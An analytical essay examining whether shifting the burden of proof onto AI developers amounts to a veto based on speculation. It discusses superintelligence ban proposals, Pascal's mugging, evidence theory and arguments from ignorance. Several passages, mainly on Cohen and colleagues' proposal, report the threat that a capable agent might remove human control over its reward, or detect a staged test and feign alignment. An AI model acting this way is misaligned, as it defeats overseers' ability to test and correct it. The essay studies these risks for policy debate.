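# Does shifting the burden of proof license unlimited speculation about AI risk?

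## What does shifting the burden of proof mean, and who proposes it for AI?

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim, and whoever bears it loses if the question stays unsettled. By default, a company may build a new AI system unless a law prevents it, and people who want such a law have to argue for it. A number of AI researchers, campaigners and politicians now think the burden should shift for the most powerful systems, so that the developer has to show a system is safe before building it. They worry mainly about superintelligence, usually defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and the harms they fear range up to human extinction.

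Objectors reply that if an unrefuted disaster were enough to stop a technology, anyone could stop any technology, because nobody can refute every disaster that someone can imagine. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which duty moves to the developer and what has to happen before it moves, two questions that courts have had to answer precisely.

### Burdens in a courtroom

Suppose a farmer sues a chemical plant for poisoning a well. The farmer must first present enough evidence for the claim to need an answer, such as a laboratory report that finds solvent in the water and delivery records showing that the plant uses the same solvent. Lawyers call this the burden of production. If the farmer has only a suspicion, the judge can dismiss the case before the plant calls any witnesses.

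The farmer also has to convince the judge or jury once they have heard everything. This is the burden of persuasion, and the standard of proof is how convinced they must be. In an ordinary civil suit, the claim has to be more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence to commit a person to a mental hospital, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict anyone of a crime. The same evidence can be enough under one standard and too little under another, even when the burden stays on the same side.

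Once the farmer has produced the laboratory report, the plant will probably lose unless it offers evidence of its own, such as a hydrologist's testimony that the groundwater flows the other way. The duty to produce evidence has shifted to the plant, but the burden of persuasion is still on the farmer, who loses if the jury finds the report and the hydrologist equally convincing.

Legislators can also move the burden of persuasion. Florida did so with its stand-your-ground law, which gives immunity from prosecution to people who use force in self-defence. Once a defendant has made an initial case for immunity, prosecutors have to show, with clear and convincing evidence, that the law's conditions do not hold. The defendant still has to go first, so prosecutors need not disprove self-defence in every assault case.

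"Shifting the burden of proof" to AI developers could mean only that they must answer a critic's evidence of danger, as in any serious argument. Or it could mean that developers also carry the burden of persuasion, so that an unsettled question counts against building. Most people who want a shift for AI want this second, heavier burden. They therefore need to explain what initial case justifies it and what standard a developer would have to meet.

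### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over the same shift in the burden of proof, which they call the precautionary principle. The name covers a family of rules that call for protective measures before scientists have established the harm. The principle is partly a response to past failures to act in time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because scientists had not proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

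In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts in the many versions of the principle. The damage condition specifies what kind of harm counts, the knowledge condition specifies how much people have to know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy specifies what they should then do. Filling in these parts differently gives very different principles, as the two best-known official wordings show.

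The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", which is a fairly demanding condition. When it is met, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action. The action required is modest, since the declaration covers only cost-effective measures. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger statement at the Wingspread conference. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it says that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

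Only the Wingspread group shifted the burden of proof. A government could follow the Rio wording exactly and still leave the burden on its regulators, as long as it required less than certainty from them.

Both wordings have the same gap. They make clear that full certainty is unnecessary, but neither sets a floor, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the plausibility a threat needs among the questions they leave open. The worry about unlimited speculation gets in through this gap in the knowledge condition. (Manson's own "catastrophe principle", on which the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to call for the remedy, has the gap at its widest.)

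### Four rules for AI

Applied to AI, different knowledge conditions give at least four rules, which run from lenient to strict.

| Rule | When development stops | When it may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-first | Those who want a restriction prove harm | They fail to prove it |
| Credible-scenario | Critics present a credible route to catastrophe and developers cannot answer it | Developers answer it, or no critic has a credible one |
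| Safety-first | From the outset, for a stated class of systems | Developers show safety to a stated standard |
| Unrestricted veto | Anyone describes a catastrophe that nobody has refuted | Developers refute every catastrophe anyone describes |

Under the harm-first rule, people who want a restriction bear both burdens, as the farmer does. Critics still bear the burden of production under the credible-scenario rule, but developers are then asked to reply.

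The Manhattan Project is a real example of that exchange. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, recounts it in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, some of the scientists worried that the detonation could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that a runaway reaction was extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. Browne objects that nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence and got a reassuring answer. He thereby accepts that a calculation could answer the worry. Under an unrestricted veto, the Trinity calculation might not have been enough, because it didn't completely rule out a runaway reaction.

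The safety-first rule is initially harsher than the unrestricted veto, because it stops work without anyone having to describe a disaster. But a developer can satisfy the safety-first rule by meeting a standard, just as a drug company can win approval for a medicine without showing that it will never hurt a patient. The veto has no such standard, so a developer who has refuted forty disaster scenarios is still blocked by the forty-first.

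### Where the proposals fall

The best-known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the plan also has "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reproduces the statement with comments from signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

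This is a safety-first rule with scientific consensus as its standard. Because the consensus need only be "broad," a few holdouts could not keep the prohibition going by themselves. Public buy-in is a separate condition that requires consent. A system could satisfy every scientist and remain illegal because most people did not want it. A person could reject the demand for consent while accepting everything the signatories believe about the burden of proof.

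Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, commented, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. His description is a little generous, since the text uses the word "prohibition", but he is right that the prohibition can be lifted. His remark also identifies an initial case for shifting the burden, which is the developers' own view of the risk. Few judges would dismiss the farmer's case for lack of evidence if the plant's own managers had said it might well poison the valley.

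Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, set nearly the same standard in *The Problem*, published online in February 2025. They say the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence, "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can do so without destroying themselves. They claim more at the outset than the Statement does, writing that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

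That claim is much stronger than saying that extinction is possible or that nobody has ruled it out. If MIRI's researchers could convince a legislature that extinction is the likely result, they would not need to shift the burden of proof, because they would have met the civil standard under the harm-first rule. By arguing that extinction is likely, they have taken on the burden of persuasion themselves. They may or may not meet it, but a critic who accuses MIRI of relying on what nobody has refuted misdescribes its argument.

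MIRI's researchers want a correspondingly heavy remedy, which is an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it. As a first step they propose an "off switch", the systems and legal framework governments would need to shut down frontier projects. Governments would identify the relevant parties, track the hardware, and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. An off switch can be justified by a weaker case than a ban because it is a smaller demand. The researchers also expect it to attract people who would not support a ban, since it would help in lesser emergencies, such as a flood of bot-driven misinformation during an epidemic.

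The campaign group ControlAI goes further than the Statement by calling for a prohibition without giving a condition for lifting it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), calls an international prohibition "the only solution", because there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control of AIs vastly more capable than they are. Even finding a technical solution might not end the prohibition. Miotti writes that a brilliant scientist's discovery would not be enough, since without government intervention nobody could stop another company or country from rushing ahead with a lethal system.

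By that reasoning, a developer who proved one system safe would still not be free to build it, at least until governments could restrain other developers. The argument is partly about ignorance and partly about a race, and evidence of safety addresses only the ignorance. It is still far from an unrestricted veto, because Miotti relies on the factual claim that nobody knows how to control such systems, and opponents can argue that this is false.

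Versions of this idea have reached two legislatures. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in the United Kingdom. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister to back the bill and the government declined. That month US senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence outright and, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. A developer could not end that pause by showing that its system is safe, because the pause would last until the government had put the rules in place.

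One criticism of the American bill comes close to defending the harm-first rule. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) continues "for what tomorrow's AI might do", and Del Schlangen adds in the article that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The first objection is about proof, that nobody should be punished for a harm that has not happened. The second is about scope, and a supporter of the safety-first rule could share it, because a ban on superintelligence that also covers ordinary products is badly drafted whoever carries the burden of proof.

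Some advocates of prohibition define its scope carefully. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates what governments should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they should only manage, which includes the powerful general systems that already exist. Aguirre wants the definitions of prohibited work to be "as crisp as possible".

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) predates all of these and is the most carefully bounded proposal. It concerns "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Its central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewards for success. If such an agent is capable enough, and people might at some point withhold its reward, it has an incentive to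 remove their control over the reward. The paper proposes that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources for building them.

Cohen explained in an interview with the Center for AI Policy why it is difficult for developers to build the agents and then test them. If testers give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control, it may succeed. If they stage a fake one, a sufficiently advanced agent may realise that it is being tested and that it will reach the real world only if it passes. It would then pretend to be aligned. Staged tests could work on weaker agents for years and produce hundreds of papers, but none of those results would apply to agents that can recognise the test.

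One objection is that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Cohen more or less agrees that it does for now. Researchers do not know how to make an agent that could thwart human control but would choose not to, so in Cohen's view nobody should try yet. Cohen would relax the rule as theory improves. Cohen also grants that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", and that the definition of such an agent does not by itself imply anything bad.

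Developers could still build other systems in the meantime. Cohen is not very worried about systems that imitate human behaviour. Another design, Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI, works inside a sealed room and pursues only the reward it can get before the door opens, so what happens outside doesn't affect that reward. The proposal by Cohen and colleagues is therefore a safety-first rule for one class of machine, which better theory could lift.

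Klotz (2026) makes the point most plainly that shifting the burden of proof need not mean a ban, in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, an otherwise rather sweeping paper. Klotz describes the precautionary principle as "a guide to the allocation of burden of proof, not an absolute prohibition". Those who want to build artificial general intelligence would have to demonstrate that the risks are "manageable". This standard is softer than consensus on safety and allows for some remaining risk.

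Klotz's argument for this conclusion is weaker than the conclusion itself. The formulation Klotz calls the principle's strongest is close to the Rio wording, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay. That wording doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone, so Klotz needs the Wingspread clause to shift it. The initial case is also odd, because Klotz argues from evolution that general intelligence has a poor record as a survival strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens*, after about 300,000 years, already faces several threats of its own making. This may be a fair point about crabs and people, but a court asked to restrict a particular machine would probably want evidence more directly related to that machine.

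Bengio keeps closest to the courtroom order, since he has the critics make their case first and then holds people who want to dismiss the danger to a high standard. His 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* starts from what he regards as a "compelling basic case" that the race to build human-level AI could end badly. Given that case and the stakes, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He adds that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid experiments with a "non-trivial risk" of producing an uncontrolled system. That would still allow experiments whose risk is trivial, which an unrestricted veto would not.

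### Does anyone defend the unrestricted veto?

None of these authors would allow a veto based on speculation alone. They shift the burden only for a class of systems and give a reason for treating that class differently, and most of them describe what would end the restriction. Philosophers who defend precaution in general also rule out such a veto. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Gardiner would let decision-makers concentrate on the worst case only where, among other conditions, the outcomes are in some sense "realistic". David Resnik's version covers threats that are "plausible and serious". Resnik requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy or a precedent, but not necessarily a probability.

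The comments that accompany the Statement on Superintelligence come closest to a defence. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, wrote that nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers and funders know that it "cannot escape human control". In the same release, Bengio asks scientists to work out how to build AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when somebody tries to misuse it, which is a standard that an ordinary tool such as a kitchen knife does not meet.

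It would be unfair to hold either man to the exact wording of a press release, and Bengio's longer essay is more careful. But a legislature that adopts a safety-first rule has to write down a standard. If it writes "cannot", a developer has to rule out every way the system might escape, including ones critics haven't thought of yet, and the rule becomes very hard to tell apart from an unrestricted veto.

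## How could an unrefuted scenario become a veto on development?

The objection to shifting the burden of proof is easiest to judge when set out as a list of premises, because different critics dispute different premises.

1. If the burden of proof shifts to developers, a catastrophic scenario blocks development until the developer refutes it.
2. A scenario counts whether or not it has any minimum probability, any stated mechanism, or any link to what AI systems can do.
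3. Anyone can describe such a scenario.
4. No developer can refute every scenario that people can describe.
5. Therefore, anyone can block any development.
6. A rule that lets anyone block any development is unacceptable.
7. Therefore, the burden of proof should not shift to developers.

Most objections are to premise 2, and hardly anyone disputes premises 3 and 4. Some people would add a plausibility threshold, a minimum probability or amount of evidence that a scenario needs before it counts. Others would require critics to state a mechanism, a causal path from an AI system's properties to the catastrophe, or to tie the scenario to abilities that testers have measured. Many advocates of restriction also say that premise 2 misdescribes them, because they have reasons for thinking the danger is substantial.

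A separate reply to Premise 1 is that a scenario that counts might require a developer to run tests or add safeguards rather than stop, and that evidence short of a refutation might be enough to answer it. Premise 6 should appeal even to very cautious people, because a veto this broad could also block safety measures.

The objection is to a rule, so it would hold even if AI were dangerous. A more familiar complaint is that the claims themselves are bad. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's version of this complaint, which is that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity fails on both counts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) bring a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone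 Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expected a book full of evidence and say they didn't find one.

If these critics are right, the veto is worse than it first appears, because developers could never refute a scenario that no observation could contradict. The claims that are hardest to test would then block development the longest.

Nobody would knowingly write premise 2 into law, but a legislature could do so unknowingly by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake, or by treating the failure to refute a scenario as evidence for it.

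### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

People who compare risks often calculate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses this calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, and most people would find that reasoning unremarkable.

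Suppose a critic gives a new AI system a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 10²⁰ lives, counting everyone who might otherwise have lived in the distant future. The expected loss is 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives. That is about twelve times Gowers's figure, although the probability is a billion times smaller. If the developer then shows that the chance is a thousand times lower than the critic thought, the critic can assume a future population a thousand times larger and get 100 million again.

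Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and it began as a puzzle about how to design an AI. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

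Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that used something like Solomonoff induction, a formal method that gives simpler hypotheses higher starting probabilities. If the shortest computer program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, so every extra bit halves it. But the mugger needs only a few more bits to add another arrow, and each arrow multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large to write out. The mugger can therefore always raise the number of victims by a larger factor than the one by which the AI lowers the threat's probability.

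Yudkowsky would not have paid, and admitted to having no satisfactory account of why not. (Yudkowsky also founded MIRI, so the person who named the mugging is one of the best-known people warning that AI will cause human extinction.)

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the puzzle as a conversation in a dark alley. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal can resist offers of money because the larger the sum, the less he believes he will receive it. So the mugger claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that this is true and that he would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

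The mugger waits until this point to offer Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal might have escaped the mugger in at least two ways. He could have refused to fix the probability before hearing the reward, as he sensibly did when the mugger offered money. He could also have rejected the assumption that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he thought that extra days added less and less value, the mugger could not keep raising the total.

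The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, and one might send only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards on both sides seem to cancel out. The mugger's numbers are finite, however, and Yudkowsky noted that finite amounts cancel only if the probabilities on each side match exactly. Otherwise, the small difference in probability, multiplied by an enormous number, determines the choice.

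Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces magic with human extinction. A stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague. The brewery that makes the beer in front of him, the stranger says, also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes the whole story one in a quadrillion. But if ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, buying the stranger a pint saves an expected ten lives.

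Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway. That reduces the ten lives to 0.1, which is still about 2,000 days of life for the price of a beer. (The mugger says 200, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

The stranger then points out that Pascal could tell such a story about anything he does. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that going to the other shop could also lead to catastrophe, because its orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood. He hopes the stories will balance out, but the stranger replies that two possible stories need not be equally likely.

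Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, relies on this kind of balance in a blog post that applies the mugging to AI. He calls the claim that AI will inevitably bring Armageddon "rank speculation" and says that opposite stories, such as AI bringing about a utopia, are just as plausible. But that is also a claim about evidence, and he gives little support for it. If neither side has evidence, we have no reason to expect the two to balance exactly and no way to tell which is more likely.

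His other argument is stronger. He imagines a planet where everyone gives money to any stranger who claims to be a stranded alien with a fortune at home. Con artists would soon take all the planet's resources, leaving nothing to help a real alien. If a rule rewards extreme claims, people will make more of them. Under an unrestricted veto, a company could stop a rival's project just by telling a frightening story about it.

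Physicists have disputed such calculations. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls criticising the safety assessments for particle colliders in 2000, when some people worried that an experiment might create "killer strangelets" and start a runaway reaction. Many colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk depends on its impact as well as its probability. If scientists can say only that the chance of destroying the Earth is below one in 50,000, the expected loss could be as high as about 100,000 people now alive. Counting future people raises that upper limit to very roughly 10¹³.

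Both figures are upper limits on the expected loss, given what the physicists had ruled out. The true probability might have been zero. It would be reasonable to ask for a better limit before switching on the machine, but it would be a mistake to claim that the experiment would kill 100,000 people on average.

Kent does not think every new risk hypothesis should paralyse people. Before anyone is swayed by a large product of probability and impact, Kent wants at least a lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses with similar or larger products. A critic who can say only that nobody has refuted a scenario can set no lower limit above zero. The upper limit on impact stops the critic from claiming a larger impact to make up for a lower probability.

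### The comparison between AI risk and Pascal's wager

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all the human lives, physical or simulated, that might ever exist. On that valuation, preventing extinction should be everyone's top priority all the time. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even the slightest chance that God exists decisive. They add that policymakers fortunately give little weight to infinities, but that the idea has a powerful hold on people who work on AI safety.

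They then leave out future generations and consider only a catastrophe that threatens billions of lives. Even a 1% risk, they argue, carries so much expected harm that governments would have to consider draconian measures such as stopping AI development. The comparison with Pascal no longer fits, because this calculation uses neither a tiny probability nor an astronomical population. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the problem requires very small probabilities as well as high stakes, and people sometimes misuse the term for high stakes alone. Few governments would ignore a well-supported 1% chance that a dam above a city will fail.

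So Narayanan and Kapoor need a different objection to the 1%, and theirs is that nobody has good grounds for the number. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of a large asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. There are no past cases of extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so in their view forecasters are guessing.

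A good track record would not help much. They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, even for much rarer events. If the events' probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The second forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred, overstating the expected loss by a factor of 10,000, and no realistic track record would reveal the error.

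This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make policy by multiplying small probabilities. It is less of a problem for someone who argues from how AI systems behave without offering a number. It also doesn't show that the true risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want policies that restrict freedom, which is close to the harm-first rule. They don't apply the same scrutiny to their own view that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. But Narayanan and Kapoor could give up their claim about the effect of restrictions and still ask the advocates of restriction for evidence.

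### Scenarios that nobody has refuted

A person can also reach the veto without multiplying anything, by reasoning that if experts cannot rule out a catastrophe, it must be a serious possibility. "Possibility" here can mean that there is some evidence for the catastrophe, or only that there is little evidence against it.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates these meanings with two terms from evidence theory, the mathematics of reasoning with incomplete knowledge. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

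Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the Belief that a roll will come up stars is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who wanted a probability might judge by the visible sides alone and say 1/3.

The same method works for opinions about AI. An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), written as [C, N, I]. Belief is then C, and Plausibility is 1 − N = C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

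| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Complete ignorance | [0, 0, 1] | 0 | Undefined | 1 |

Both experts in the table could truthfully report a 25% probability of catastrophe, a figure Lohn takes from a study of forecasters worried about AI. The first has weighed a good deal of evidence and found most of it reassuring. The second knows next to nothing, and the Plausibility is 0.997 because this expert has so little evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim to know which expert the real forecasters resemble, and recommends asking experts separately about the evidence for and against.

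With complete ignorance, Belief is 0 and Plausibility is 1, whatever the scenario. (Probability is undefined, because its formula gives 0 divided by 0.) A critic might claim that a new weather model will bring down civilisation through a process nobody has yet imagined. With no evidence for or against this claim, its Plausibility is 1, the highest possible value and higher than that of a danger scientists have studied and partly ruled out.

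Real ignorance is seldom so complete. People have run many weather models without harm, which is some evidence that they are safe. But this kind of evidence lowers Plausibility only a little, whereas a refutation would have to lower it to 0. A rule that counts every unrefuted scenario therefore admits any scenario with a Plausibility above 0, which in practice is nearly all of them. It also gives critics a perverse reason to choose dangers that nobody has investigated, since research into a danger might turn up evidence against it.

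When Lohn combines expert judgments, the result depends heavily on what the experts mean by the weight they don't assign to catastrophe. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If the remaining weight is pure ignorance, the weight on neither expert's evidence supporting a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so their combined Belief in one is 0.32 and their combined Plausibility is 1. If the remaining weight is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to between 0.03 and 0.042, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between the experts.

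The assumption of independence matters. Ten experts who were each 15% certain and otherwise ignorant would have a combined Belief of about 0.80. If all ten had read the same essay, that number would be far too high, because the same evidence would be counted ten times. For such cases, Lohn recommends a different method that looks for agreement instead of adding evidence together.

Lohn writes that the great ignorance about AI "may lead to alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". If legislators acted on those numbers alone, they would come close to adopting the unrestricted veto. A court, by contrast, dismisses the case of the farmer with the poisoned well if the laboratory report has not arrived. The Plausibility of the farmer's claim is high at that point, because nobody has shown that the plant did not pollute the well, but the burden of production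 requires some Belief.

Requiring a minimum probability would exclude Bostrom's mugger, whose story has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being true. It would do less to stop arguments from ignorance, because a critic could present a Plausibility of 1, which means only that no evidence counts against the scenario, as though it were a high probability. Requiring some supporting evidence would stop that critic but might admit the mugger, because his own word is slight evidence that he is telling the truth. A legislature that wants to avoid the veto has to guard against both kinds of argument.

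Ignorance can still be a good reason to find out more. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell starts from the premise that "we can't be confident" humanity would long survive superintelligence. That premise is partly about a lack of evidence for safety, so it resembles the reasoning behind the veto. But Chappell also gives reasons to think that such systems might arrive soon and that people might gradually lose power to them, and he concludes only that the risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

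### When a failure to refute is evidence

Logic textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with examples such as the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, show that some arguments of this kind are reasonable and that the textbook examples are merely weak. If careful trials of a drug find no side effects, that is a good reason to think the drug is safe. This argument is stronger than the one about ghosts because the trials would probably have found any side effects.

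Suppose a disaster scenario starts with a probability of 0.1%, and reviewers look for a fact that would refute it. If the scenario is false, they have a 90% chance of finding one. If it is true, they have a 5% chance of wrongly believing they have refuted it. When they find nothing, the scenario's probability rises to about 0.94%, because they are 9.5 times as likely to find nothing if it is true (95%) as if it is false (10%).

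If the reviewers spent only an afternoon on the scenario and had just a 10% chance of refuting it if it were false, their failure to refute it barely raises its probability, to about 0.106%. If nobody examined the scenario, its probability doesn't change.

Browne complains that nobody has checked whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, as the Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That may be a good reason to check, but the lack of a result doesn't make catastrophe more likely. MIRI's researchers can claim a little more, because they have searched for a reliable method of control for a long time without finding one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a small group was to find a method if one exists.

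People also make the opposite mistake of treating missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that people should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee its effects. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there would have been no evidence whether or not it could.

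Alexander's own advice for total uncertainty is to assign a probability of 50%. That may work for a single question, but it can't be a rule for disaster scenarios, because the probabilities of three mutually exclusive catastrophes would add up to 150%.

Someone who fears a threat can even treat the lack of evidence for it as confirmation. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky discusses Earl Warren, California's attorney general in 1942, who supported the internment of Japanese Americans. When a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the saboteurs were waiting. But sabotage was more likely if there were saboteurs than if there were none, so its absence should have made him less suspicious.

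Some arguments about AI come near this mistake. If, as Cohen and colleagues fear, a dangerous agent would pass a staged safety test as easily as a safe one, then a pass is no evidence either way, and that is as far as their argument goes. Someone who treated the pass itself as a sign of danger would be reasoning like Warren, unless dangerous agents pass more often than safe ones. (They might, if a safe agent makes honest mistakes that a careful deceiver would avoid, but a critic would have to show it.)

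A court can also act on missing evidence without deciding what is true. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, distinguishes two conclusions that missing evidence can support in a trial, one about what is plausibly true and one about what the court should take as true. A judge who acquits a defendant because the prosecution has no evidence may still suspect that the defendant did it.

A safety-first rule for AI can work the same way, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a lack of proof of safety makes a catastrophe likely. But a legislature still needs a reason to presume against developers. For AI, the obvious reason is the size of the possible loss, and if that is the only reason, Pascal's mugger could also use it to justify his demand.

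## Would such a veto also forbid the precaution?

A legislature that puts the burden of proof on developers because so much is at stake should also ask what could go wrong if they stop. Neil Manson raised this problem in 2002 as an objection to the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare this problem to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Someone might believe in God as a precaution against hell, but that belief could also send them there, because for all anyone knows God punishes people who believe only to be safe. By the same reasoning, people should both believe and not believe.

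Manson gives a climate example, which Rendall (2017) repeats in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, and they could start a nuclear war. This is unlikely, but nobody can rule it out. A rule that requires the cuts merely because runaway warming is possible would therefore also forbid them, because this war is possible too.

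### The same problem for a halt to AI

Suppose a legislature must decide whether a company may build a very capable AI system. A critic says that people might lose control of the system and that it might then kill everyone. The company replies that a pandemic that would kill nearly everyone might break out in ten years, and that this system might be the only way to design a vaccine in time. Nobody can refute either story. If an unrefuted story of catastrophe is enough to block an option, the legislature is barred from both allowing the system and forbidding it, although it has to do one or the other.

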